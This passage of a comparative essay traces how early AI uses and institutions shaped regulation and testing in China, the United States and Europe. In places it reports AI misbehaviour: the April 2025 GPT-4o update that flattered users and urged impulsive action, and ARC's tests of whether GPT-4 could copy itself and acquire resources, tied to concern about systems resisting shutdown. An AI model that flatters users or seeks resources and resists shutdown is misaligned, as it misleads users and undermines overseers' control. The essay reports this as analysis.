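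Before the events of that April, ByteDance lost nothing when a crude joke slipped through its filter, and might even have gained a viewer. Afterward, it could lose an entire product if enough such jokes got through, but still lost only a few views when it wrongly removed a harmless one. It therefore had good reason to remove too much.

The pressure came from officials who objected to an early use of AI, not from ByteDance's customers, who were evidently happy with the jokes. Pierson's narrow definition of path dependence would exclude such a reaction, because the authorities pushed the company off its path. Sheehan thinks the officials' main concern was responsibility. The Party had always been able to hold a person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao had handed that decision to an algorithm. This helps explain why the remedies involved an editor-in-chief and thousands of reviewers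 rather than just a better filter.

There were other reasons to regulate these platforms. In 2016 a student died after a dubious treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu, and state television later accused Toutiao of showing misleading medical advertisements. An employee of another app told Sheehan that the team added more sexual content to people's feeds whenever its monthly user numbers began to fall.

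### Five sets of rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote the main rules that followed or led their drafting. Each set covered a newer technology than the last, but the main requirements changed much less.

| Year of issue | Services covered | Security assessment | Filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | New technology in online news | By the company before use, then by officials | No algorithm registry yet |
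| 2018 | Forums, short video, streaming and similar services | By the company or a third party, with a report before launch | No algorithm registry yet |
| 2021 | Algorithms that recommend, rank, filter or dispatch | Required | In a new registry, within ten working days of launch |
| 2022 | AI-generated or edited text, images, sound and video | Required for new products and functions | In the same registry |
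| 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Required | In the same registry, with approval before release in practice |

All five sets of rules share a phrase. The 2017 rules, translated by DigiChina as *Security Assessment and Management Regulations Concerning New Technologies and New Applications* (2017), told news services to judge a new technology by its "public opinion nature and social mobilization capacity". Officials wanted to know whether it could change what people think or get them to act together. The 2018 rules applied nearly the same test to any online service that lets people express opinions or could incite them to act, and the later rules used it to decide who must file.

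According to DigiChina's *New Rules Target Public Opinion and Mobilization Online in China* (2018), the 2018 rules also set out what a company should check, including whether it had enough staff to review content, whether it verified users' identities and kept logs, and how well it could prevent harmful information from spreading. The company also had to have a complaints system and be ready to help the police and security agencies. But nothing on the list required it to measure how often it removed lawful material, so a service that deleted far too much could apparently pass.

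At the end of 2021, the CAC and three other agencies issued provisions on recommendation algorithms that turned several of the demands on Toutiao into general duties. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) shows that companies had to set up manual intervention, promote "mainstream value orientations" on front pages and lists of popular searches, and maintain a database of features for spotting illegal content. Users gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations and to receive an explanation if an algorithm had a major influence on their interests. Toutiao readers therefore had rights that people flagged by police cameras did not. In Sheehan's view, the rules give citizens meaningful protection from companies but not from the party-state.

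The 2021 provisions also created the algorithm registry. Companies with influence over public opinion had to submit the type and purpose of each algorithm and a self-assessment report, and the government published part of each filing. The registry's user manual shows that officials also wanted to know about training data and the use of biometric information. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan 2023) describes the registry as scaffolding that makes each later regulation easier to build. The registry also burdened companies, some of which had to make more than five filings for a single app.

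The deep-synthesis provisions of November 2022 extended the registry to AI-generated and AI-edited media. The version in CYRILLA, a collection of internet law, expressly requires providers to follow the filing procedure in the recommendation provisions. AGORA's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) requires them to review both what users type and what the system produces, by machine or by hand. This applied an existing practice for policing posts to a model's outputs. Providers also had to label realistic synthetic content, a duty with little precedent in the regulation of news feeds.

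OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC and its partners finalised those provisions. They already covered machine-written text, but the CAC decided they were inadequate and published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023. The draft would have required both training data and generated content to be "true and accurate", which no developer of language models could guarantee. The final version, released in July after a public debate, was considerably less restrictive. It also dropped a provision for fines when companies disobeyed orders to correct violations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *China's Cyberspace Administration Releases "Interim" Rules Regulating the Use of Generative AI* (2023). Evidently the inherited framework did not stop officials from relaxing their demands when they wanted a domestic industry to grow.

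Officials' use of the registry changed more than its legal text did. China has long required people to register websites, construction projects and the colour of their cars, usually just to create a record. Under the 2021 provisions, the CAC had to issue a filing number within 30 working days if a company's papers were complete. In 2023, Sheehan found, officials began to withhold acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe enough, so a filing came to work much like a licence. A draft standard that October proposed numerical tests to pass before acceptance, and a national standard followed in 2025.

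Later rules continued to build on earlier ones. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites the recommendation and deep-synthesis provisions as part of its legal basis. The agency's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on recent filings, reports that by 31 October 2026 companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services and registered another 955 applications that use models already filed. The notice still applies to services with "public opinion properties or social mobilization capacity", nine years after a similar phrase appeared in the rules for online news.

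That phrase means officials decide which systems to examine by a service's influence on the public, whereas California's law goes by the amount of computing power used to train a model. A company's internal model may therefore not qualify, even if it is much more capable than a chatbot that clearly does because it has a large audience. The filing system started from a content regulator's concerns, though TC260's governance frameworks have since drawn attention to other dangers.

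### Delivery riders, sociologists and Tencent

Sheehan traced the texts and found that people outside the government added a good deal to them, so this history is not one of political control alone.

The clearest case is Article 20 of the recommendation provisions, which protects workers whose pay and schedules depend on algorithms. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* described how two delivery companies, Meituan and Ele.me, set such short delivery times that riders ran red lights and sometimes died. The story relied heavily on research by Sun Ping and other Chinese sociologists, who had borrowed ideas from American academics. It caused a public outcry, and the next summer seven agencies told platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of "the strictest". The CAC released its draft of the provisions in August 2021, and advisers who helped with it told Sheehan that the *Renwu* story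 had led to the protections for workers.

This was also a dispute about which errors in delivery-time estimates were acceptable. The companies had been favouring customers, who are annoyed by estimates that are too long, over riders, who are endangered by estimates that are too short. Meituan later stated in its registry filing that its algorithm calculates four delivery times and uses the longest. The government wrote protections for riders but also detained the leaders of their strikes, and it is unclear whether riders' lives improved much.

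Companies influenced the rules as well. Officials used the term "deepfakes" until Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, proposed the more neutral "deep synthesis" in a May 2020 report, and the CAC adopted it. Tencent's definition also covered AI-generated text and many harmless uses, so the company may have helped bring much more of its own industry under regulation.

The idea for the registry may have come from outside the government. The legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after the student's death, so that people could tell whether Baidu had manipulated its results for money. During the CAC's consultations, another expert pointed to New York City's directory of the algorithms that its agencies use. China's registry exposes companies, rather than the government, to scrutiny. If either story is right, the registry, which now helps officials control political content,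 began as an idea for protecting consumers or holding a city government to account.

Early uses influenced the rules more broadly than the original hypothesis suggests, since food delivery and medical advertising affected them alongside the news feed. But food delivery and medical advertising mostly added particular duties and tools. Who had to file still depended on influence over public opinion, and worker protection did not become a test for chatbots.

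### Where the mark lies

If the early uses of AI mainly affected companies, comparing today's developers should reveal the effect, because they work under the same national rules but have very different origins.

| Developer | Origin | Connection with the early uses |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm, set it up in 2023 | None obvious |
| Z.ai | Researchers from Tsinghua University started it in 2019 as Zhipu | Indirect at most |
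| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, a former SenseTime executive, co-founded it in 2021 | Through its founder |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, then cloud computing | Recommendation, mostly of products |
| ByteDance | News feeds and short videos | Direct |
| SenseTime | Academic research on computer vision | Direct, through police cameras |
| iFlytek | Academic research on speech | Direct, through police voice recognition |

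Several of China's best-known language models therefore come from companies without a direct police past. SenseTime and iFlytek also build large language models, so they would make a useful comparison with DeepSeek and Z.ai. If habits from police work survived at SenseTime and iFlytek, their models should flag or refuse more than the law requires, and more than the other companies' models do. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman have studied how police contracts affected companies' later software, but for facial recognition rather than chatbots. With so few developers, even a perfect result would be weak evidence. If the three companies with a direct police past were the three most cautious of the seven, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 35.

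The categories in the table are also not clear-cut. Tsinghua researchers developed the face-matching algorithm for the police ministry's database, but a university that large could easily have a language-model group that has nothing in common with that project. MiniMax's founder, Yan, came from SenseTime, a surveillance supplier, but the company made its name with consumer products. His work history alone doesn't show whether he brought SenseTime's habits with him or was glad to leave them behind.

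ByteDance is the most plausible case of a company that kept a habit, since it had thousands of human reviewers years before it had a chatbot. But the law soon required something similar. Zhang promised the 10,000 reviewers in April 2018, and by the end of November the security-assessment rules required companies to check that they had enough staff to review content. The pressure never stopped, so nobody can say whether ByteDance would have kept so many reviewers without it. High-Flyer, by contrast, set up DeepSeek in the year the generative AI measures took effect, so if DeepSeek screens its public chatbot much as ByteDance does, current regulation is enough to explain why.

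The evidence of persistence is much better for the regulator. Sheehan infers that one bureau of the CAC drafted the recommendation and deep-synthesis provisions and another drafted the generative AI rules. The second bureau still kept the first one's registry. There is also continuity in the technical organisations around the CAC. In 2019 the CAC asked an industry alliance to study recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, with a government think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, leading the work. By 2020 that work had produced a certificate for "trustworthy" news recommendation. When the alliance set up a committee on AI safety and security in September 2023, it chose the same leader, Shi Lin.

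The alliance and the think tank also certify turnstiles that use face recognition, and companies can use these certificates to sell to government buyers. This is one of the few links between the police and platform strands, though it shows only that the same bodies evaluate both kinds of product. Officials' fear of collective action may be a more important connection. ChinaFile found many government documents and media reports warning, in identical language, that people could "cross jurisdictions to band together, stir up trouble, and assemble illegally". The phrase "social mobilization capacity" expresses much the same worry about the internet. This shared fear could have made the cameras and the content rules look alike even if the cameras did not influence the rules.

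That anxiety is much older than commercial AI. China Media Project traces the slogan "public opinion guidance", which Zhang used in his apology, to the crackdown on the Tiananmen protests in 1989, and the Party had largely decided which news stories were prominent since taking power in 1949. The early uses of AI therefore help explain Chinese regulators' methods, but not why they care about political content. Without the quarrel over Toutiao, the CAC would probably still have screened chatbots in 2023, but it might have started without an algorithm registry or officials who had already questioned engineers about how their systems worked.

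## The United States: from defence contests and online experiments to frontier testing

The Defense Department was one of the main funders of American AI research from the field's early days, decades before AI had a mass market. In the 1980s its research agency, DARPA, introduced a form of testing that researchers worldwide now take for granted. Search engine and social network companies later developed another form, live experiments on users. The military also has demanding rules for autonomous weapons, but the evidence that today's tests for dangerous capabilities grew out of them is poor.

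### The common task method

Speech recognition had a bad reputation when DARPA returned to it in the 1980s. John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, had chaired the 1966 report that persuaded the US government to stop funding machine translation. In 1969 he wrote to an acoustics journal that speech recognition attracted money much as schemes for turning water into gasoline did. In *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary, Liberman recounts Pierce's complaint that a typical researcher built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite. "The work has been an experience, not an experiment," Pierce wrote. From 1975 to 1986, American researchers in speech recognition and machine translation could get almost no government money.

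Charles Wayne, who started a new DARPA speech programme in 1986, needed an answer to Pierce. He adopted a practice from Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which compared algorithms on fixed data, and made it a contest between research groups. This is the common task method:

1. The sponsor picks a narrow task, such as turning recorded speech into text.
2. Every team gets the same training recordings, with correct transcripts.
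3. The organisers hold back other recordings for the test.
4. Each team runs its system on the test recordings, and a neutral body scores the results with a formula fixed in advance. For DARPA this was usually the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement agency.
5. The teams compare scores and methods, and some months later they do it again.

The usual measure of speech recognition is the word error rate, (S + D + I) / N, where S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words spoken. If an officer says "do not fire yet", one system might write "do not fire it" and another "do now fire yet". Both have an error rate of 25%, although only the second reverses the command. Any single score depends on how errors are weighted, and the word error rate weights them all equally.

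The military customer influenced the choice of tasks. *A Snapshot of Two DARPA Speech and Natural Language Programs* (Wayne, 1991) described the aim as technology that the Defense Department needed for a wide variety of applications. In one 1989 contest, systems extracted facts from Navy messages. Government sponsors also favoured translation into English because they wanted to know what the rest of the world was saying, whereas Microsoft later worked on translation out of English because it had products to sell abroad.

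Many researchers disliked the contests at first and complained that they felt back in kindergarten. In 1992 a National Security Agency official worried that the teams' approaches were becoming too similar and that the tests were drawing effort towards whatever was easy to score. But the contests gave sponsors proof of gradual progress, even without a product to show. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, write that no other sort of programme could have been funded at the time, at least in America. Teams that had resented two tests a year began testing themselves every hour, and AT&T took part without DARPA funding.

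This is unusually good evidence for the second link, from an early customer's demands to a lasting habit. Liberman reports that speech and language researchers came to use the method even when no funder required it, so the habit outlasted its cause, a defence agency's need to convince sceptics.

DARPA spread the method but did not invent it. Jelinek's IBM group used it first for speech, and Bill Highleyman had set out many of its principles in a 1959 thesis on handwriting recognition and mailed his data to other researchers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces benchmarks in computing to buyers who ran the same program on several machines to decide which to purchase. Machine-learning researchers also had their own reasons to want common tests. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook, gives some of the credit for these tests to David Aha,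 a graduate student who put a collection of datasets online, and some to DARPA's support for TIMIT, an influential set of speech recordings.

By the 2010s this method had become the usual way to prove a new algorithm's worth in machine learning. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow another researcher's term, the "iron rule", for the field's norm that a new algorithm gains acceptance largely by beating the best existing score. The statistician David Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, argues that shared data, shared code and open contests drove AI's rapid progress more than any particular technique. He thinks a rival to the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest could have started a similar boom if someone had entered it instead.

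A benchmark score only estimates how a model will do on more data from the same source, and only if the test data are independent of the model, drawn at random from one stable source and numerous enough. Suppose a chatbot refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests in a test. Statistically, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. People who want to misuse a model look for requests that work instead of sending random ones, so the failure rate for their requests may be much higher.

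Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 researchers, product staff and policy analysts in the United States for *More than Marketing?*. Academics generally accepted public benchmarks as a measure of research progress, but people in product and policy work often found them inadequate for real decisions. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high score did not guarantee deployment.

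Developers of frontier models still advertise their benchmark scores, but the habit is no longer distinctively American. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish results on many of the same benchmarks as OpenAI, as one would expect if laboratories in different countries belong to a single field and copy one another. A defence agency's early choice has evidently affected AI testing across countries, so it can't explain why they now differ.

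### NIST and face recognition

NIST's face recognition tests grew out of the Face Recognition Technology programme (FERET), whose customer was much like the Chinese police. The Defense Department's counterdrug technology office started FERET in 1993 to help security, intelligence and law enforcement staff. Defence and police officials jointly chose the first research teams. Many earlier papers had claimed more than 95% accuracy on images of fewer than 50 people, often collected by the researchers themselves. According to NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)*, the programme assembled 14,126 images of 1,199 people independently of the developers and tested everyone's algorithms on them.

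The first test, in August 1994, had three parts. The first measured how well algorithms recognised people from a gallery of 316. The second, the false-alarm test, measured how well they rejected faces that were not in the gallery, and the third examined the effect of changes in pose. The sponsors wanted the technology for policing and intelligence, but their programme measured false positives from the beginning. Developing technology for surveillance customers therefore does not inevitably lead an industry to ignore false positives.

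In a report on the programme, NIST called FERET's database and evaluation method "de facto standards". Jonathon Phillips, who ran FERET from an Army laboratory, moved to NIST and continued the work there. Route Fifty's *Who is It?* (2002) reported that NIST was testing systems from 14 vendors under a mandate in the USA Patriot Act, the security law passed after the attacks of September 2001. The counterdrug office later wrote that it was proud of the "imprint" FERET had left on biometrics. The word also fits in its sociological sense, since the method survived a change of agency and the end of its original funding.

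Unlike the speech contests, which reduced performance to one number, NIST's face tests fix the rate of one error and measure the other. Patrick Grother, who ran the face tests, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018) that a single percentage cannot express an algorithm's accuracy. In the searches that the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* describes, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that no more than 0.3% of searches for people who are not in the database return a match, and then counts how many people in the database the algorithm misses.

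The best-known test to report both errors is *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019), which ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs. False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. Most other work had reported only false negatives and so missed the larger differences. *FRVT Part 3* gives separate figures because the two errors matter to different people. A false negative only annoys a legitimate user at a locked door, but it is a security problem in a system that looks for deported people at a border.

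NIST's careful testing did not ensure that police used face recognition well. In investigations, police often have the software return a fixed number of candidates, however weak the resemblance. The false positive rate for people who are not in the database is then 100% by design, and an officer must judge whether any candidate is a real match. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 after a face search wrongly matched him to video of a shoplifter. NIST's testing could not have prevented this, because the mistake was treating a candidate as a suspect.

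The tests also complicate the comparison with China. ChinaFile's police tenders usually asked for a recognition rate and set no limit on wrongful stops, but some of the suppliers were competing in NIST's tests, which measured both missed matches and false positives, so Chinese engineers knew how to measure false positives. Biometric Update's *Newer algorithms join incumbent facial recognition developers among accuracy leaders* listed Megvii among the top vendors in July 2023. Its *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reported that another Chinese company, Cloudwalk, was still among the most accurate in 2026, when developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms for one-to-one matching.

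### Rules for autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot.

Testing must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. If a weapon cannot complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or ask the operator before continuing. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. If the algorithm, the mission or the expected enemy countermeasures later change substantially, the weapon needs a new review. The directive sets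 no numerical limit on errors and leaves the department's research chief to set minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

The exemptions are broad. Weapons that only engage targets a person has selected can skip the senior review, and so can supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks by missiles and other equipment. The second exemption seems to cover the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, at least in their defensive role, although they would still need ordinary testing. The directive also excludes cyber capabilities and any system that is not a weapon, so a language model that summarises intelligence for the officer choosing targets could fall outside it.

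The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group, but Breaking Defense found that it imposed no major new limits. An official told the outlet that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

Since then the pressure has been to move faster. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the staff of the Pentagon's independent testing office to be cut by about half. That office has to judge whether many of these weapons have met the directive's testing standards. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that it also required a review every year, the policy's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum's stated aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office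 of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks of any revision that shortened testing or reduced human judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his warning that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm.

The update was still pending in late July, when Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for clearer definitions rather than a complete rewrite. A Senate committee had meanwhile approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If an administration can reopen a 14-year-old testing policy with one memorandum, the habits behind it may be less durable than Pierson's argument about public institutions suggests.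 Even inside the Pentagon, the question of how much testing is enough remains unsettled despite the friendly-fire deaths of 2003.

### Google leaves Project Maven

Most companies that build frontier models never went through this kind of review, and Google's experience in 2018 helps explain why. The Pentagon had started Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts who had far more drone video than they could watch. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles. The company said the software flagged images for human review and was for non-offensive uses only.

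More than 3,000 employees argued in a letter that Google should not be in the business of war and asked it to cancel its work on Project Maven. About a dozen resigned. In June 2018 Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following year. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, then published AI principles that ruled out weapons but not all military work. Project Maven continued with other contractors.

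The employees objected to the purpose of the software and would presumably have objected to an accurate version too. Their protest also reverses the original hypothesis, since the engineers' attitudes determined which customer the company would serve, rather than the customer shaping their attitudes. Google dropped its pledge on weapons in February 2025, and OpenAI had begun to relax its own ban on military uses a year earlier. But both companies had already published frameworks for testing frontier models by then, so military sales are unlikely to have been the source of those frameworks.

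### Live experiments

In a live experiment, or A/B test, a company shows two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. Because the groups are random, the company can attribute a large enough difference in their behaviour to the product. It then keeps the version that does better on its chosen measure. Google ran an early A/B test in 2000 to decide how many search results to show per page, and large platforms now run thousands of tests every year.

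The method is very good at detecting small changes in common behaviour. Suppose 100,000 people see each version of a chatbot, and 5,000 in the first group click a thumbs-up button to approve of an answer, compared with 5,500 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a million trials. Now suppose the second version also doubles the risk of some serious harm, from one user in 100,000 to two. The company would expect one case in the first group and two in the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Across 500 million users, though, the same change would harm 5,000 more people.

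The platforms that relied on live experiments also knew a good deal about how such experiments fail. One way is through a misleading choice of measure. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2012), by Ron Kohavi and colleagues at Microsoft, describes a bug in an experiment on the Bing search engine that gave some users very poor results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% because people had not found what they wanted and searched again. Revenue per user rose by more than 30% because the advertisements had become relatively more useful and people clicked on them. The paper recommends measuring how often people return to Bing instead.

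### The flattering model of April 2025

OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows what can happen when a developer applies this method to a general-purpose model. The company described the events in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025. A sycophantic model flatters users or agrees with them when it should not.

OpenAI wanted to make better use of feedback, memory and newer data. Among other changes, it began to reward the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company later concluded that together they had probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

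Before release, the updated model generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small live experiment seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talked with it at length thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were mainly concerned about tone and did not identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process included no test for it.

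OpenAI then chose to rely on the numbers despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later called wrong. It began releasing the new model on 24 April and finished the next day. The model validated users' doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

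OpenAI used thumbs-up data both to train the model, partly to win users' approval, and to judge it, partly by whether it had won that approval. The live experiment was therefore unlikely to reveal that approval was the problem. The tests for catastrophic misuse could not reveal it either, because they covered knowledge of weapons or hacking, which a model does not need in order to flatter users. In the review, only the human testers noticed a sign of trouble, but they could not quantify it, and the company gave more weight to the numerical results.

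This resembles ByteDance's early news feed, where Zhang Yiming learned from internal tests that serious stories reduced viewership. There is also direct evidence that OpenAI's testing tools and some of its people came from social media. Vijaye Raji worked at Facebook for about a decade before founding Statsig, which sells software for live experiments. OpenAI was a customer, and in September 2025 it bought Statsig and put Raji in charge of engineering for its consumer products. But this history explains where OpenAI got a convenient method better than it explains why the company trusted the result, because OpenAI had no early history in search or advertising, and any company with hundreds of millions of users would have good reasons to test changes on a few of them first.

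One bad release is also not enough to establish how often OpenAI's testers lose such arguments, since a release that their doubts prevented would probably have gone unreported. Within a week of the failure, the company promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the live experiment looks good. That is a substantial change to its evaluation norms.

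### Where tests for dangerous capabilities came from

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could cause large-scale harm or give serious help to someone attempting it. Testers look for the worst thing the model can do, rather than the average user's reaction, which is what a live experiment measures. Military planners and computer-security specialists have long worked this way, but the evidence that the practice came from American defence is mixed.

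| Part of current testing | Earlier practice | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|
| Experts attack the model ("red teaming") | Cold War war games, later computer security | Strong: developers adopted the name and the method, and recruited security specialists |
| Hacking puzzles with a hidden text to find | "Capture the flag" contests among security researchers | Strong: OpenAI has used puzzles from public contests |
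| Questions about making biological weapons | Biosecurity research, much of it for governments | Strong: Anthropic worked with Gryphon Scientific, which had assessed risky virus research for the US government |
| Attempts to make the model copy itself or acquire money | AI safety writing about systems that seek power | Strong: researchers from that community designed the tests |
| Levels of capability with matching safeguards | Biosafety levels for laboratories | Strong: Anthropic named them as its model |
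| Approval before development and again before release | Directive 3000.09 | Weak: the steps look similar, but no borrowing is on record |

The testing of GPT-4 is the clearest example of the AI safety community's role. Before releasing the model in March 2023, OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts try to make it misbehave, in areas that included cybersecurity, biological risk and international security. It also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, who had previously led AI alignment work at OpenAI. ARC tested whether the model could obtain resources and copy itself to new computers, and found in preliminary experiments that it could not do so effectively. No military buyer had asked for this test. It addressed safety researchers' long-standing concern that a capable system might seek resources and resist being switched off,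 whatever goal its makers gave it.

Two months later, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) set out the general approach. Toby Shevlane wrote it with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several universities and research groups. When Anthropic published the first major safety framework that September, it credited ARC's evaluation team, which later became METR, with originating the broader idea and inspiring its approach. OpenAI published a framework in December and Google DeepMind did so the next May. The origin of these frameworks is unusually well recorded, though their thresholds have since changed.

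Defence and security work therefore supplied many of the techniques, while the AI safety community had the most influence on the decision that developers should look for catastrophic dangers before release and base safeguards on the results. The founders' beliefs explain that decision better than the companies' early customers do. OpenAI and Anthropic had no weapons business to learn from, and Google had just spent several years avoiding weapons work. But the safety community's ideas may have spread easily in the United States because the country already had many people who knew how to attack computer networks or assess biological threats. Governments had paid for much of these people's experience, and a laboratory that wanted such tests in 2023 could hire them.

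The two histories came together at NIST, where the US government set up an AI Safety Institute in late 2023. This put frontier testing in the agency that had scored DARPA's speech contests and was still publishing both error rates for face recognition. In April 2024 the government appointed Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety. NIST had decades of experience in running fair tests. Its face recognition staff could score an algorithm's answers because they knew who was in every photograph, but nobody has an equivalent answer key for whether a model could help someone start an epidemic.

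## Europe: from product safety and data protection to the AI Act

European officials could draw on two bodies of law when they began to regulate AI. Product-safety law sets out what a manufacturer must do before selling a machine or a medical device, and data-protection law limits what organisations may do with information about people. Both took shape before there was much of an AI industry, so early uses of AI can't have produced them. These laws explain much about how Europe regulates AI, but much less about the companies that build its most capable models.

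### How a product gets its CE mark

The European product-safety system began largely as a way to help trade. In 1979 the Court of Justice ruled on Cassis de Dijon, a French liqueur that Germany refused to admit because it contained too little alcohol. The court held that a country could block goods lawfully sold elsewhere in the Community only for essential reasons such as public health. European law at the time spelled out the technical details of each kind of product, and governments had to agree on them unanimously. In 1985 ministers adopted a "New Approach", which the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) explains in detail. It works roughly like this:

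1. The law states essential requirements, such as protecting a machine's operator from moving parts, and leaves out the technical details.
2. European standards bodies write the details. Manufacturers need not follow these standards, but the law presumes that a product built to them meets the requirements they cover. The authorities then have to prove otherwise.
3. The manufacturer analyses the risks, tests the product and compiles technical documentation, which it must usually keep for ten years.
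4. For some products, a notified body also checks the design, the finished goods or the factory's quality system. This is an independent organisation that a national government has judged competent.
5. The manufacturer signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.
6. Public authorities monitor products on the market and can act against unsafe ones.

Conformity assessment is the check that a product meets the legal requirements, and it takes place in the third and fourth steps. Legislators choose from eight basic procedures, lettered A to H. Under procedure A the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself, while under G a notified body examines every item. A CE mark therefore doesn't show that anyone outside the company has inspected the product, and the Commission's guide calls it a "key indicator (but not proof)" of compliance. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence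 Act* (2021) contrasts this with the regulation of medicines, where a public authority must approve a drug before sale.

### A tolerable failure rate for a paper guillotine

Functional safety is the part of a machine's safety that depends on its control system working correctly when needed. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) works through the example of a hydraulic guillotine that cuts stacks of paper. The operator has to position the paper under the knife by hand, so the designer can't simply fence off the blade.

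The designer starts by assessing the risk. The knife could cause a serious, irreversible injury, such as amputating a hand. The operator is exposed to it more than once every 15 minutes and could almost never get out of the way in time. The protective functions must therefore meet the highest of five performance levels, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours.

That limit determines much of the design. The operator has to press two buttons within half a second and keep holding them, which keeps both hands away from the knife. Releasing either button stops the cut, and springs pull the knife back. Two different kinds of processor read the buttons separately, and the machine stops if their results disagree. Pressure sensors reveal a stuck valve. Hauke and colleagues calculate that the finished design would fail dangerously 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour, which is just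 within the limit. At 1,920 working hours a year, that is about one dangerous failure in 5,400 years of use, or in 460 million cuts.

The calculation does not count needless stops. For example, it assumes that half of all component failures in the processors' electronics are dangerous and leaves out the rest. The designer limits false negatives very strictly and tolerates false positives, because a needless stop wastes a little time, while a miss may lead to someone losing a hand. Some Chinese police buyers also accepted many false alarms to avoid misses, but the burden of those alarms fell on passers-by, whereas the guillotine's owner bears the burden of a needless stop.

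Engineers can estimate how fast a component wears out, but this arithmetic doesn't work for software, because a programming mistake is there from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. Hauke and colleagues cite an estimate of about 25 errors per 1,000 lines of ordinary code. The standard for machine controls therefore regulates how people write the software. It requires a written specification, coding rules, tests, a record of changes and a review by someone other than the author. The reviewer should be more independent where a failure would be more dangerous. So before the AI Act, European engineers were used to accepting a well-documented process when they could not measure a failure rate.

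### From Hesse to the GDPR

The German state of Hesse passed the world's first data-protection law in October 1970. Sweden followed in 1973 and France in 1978 (González Fuster, 2014, *Privacy and the Protection of Personal Data Avant la Lettre*). The early laws were partly a response to computers in public administration. Ulrich Seidel, who wrote about the subject before Hesse passed its law, argues that the law mainly protected the data themselves, for instance with backups. He says the idea of protecting the people described in the data came from elsewhere, including his own work.

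A West German census did much to establish data protection as a right. The government planned to ask residents more than 150 questions in 1983 and to use the answers to update local registers as well as to compile statistics, according to IAPP's *Privacy Law and History* (2013). After public protests, the Constitutional Court struck down parts of the census law that December, holding that people have a right, within limits, to decide how others use their personal data. *Why Germans value data protection so much* (Zinn, 2026) traces German caution to two dictatorships that systematically collected data for repression. That is plausible for Germany, but Sweden had no such dictatorship and passed a national data protection law several years before West Germany did.

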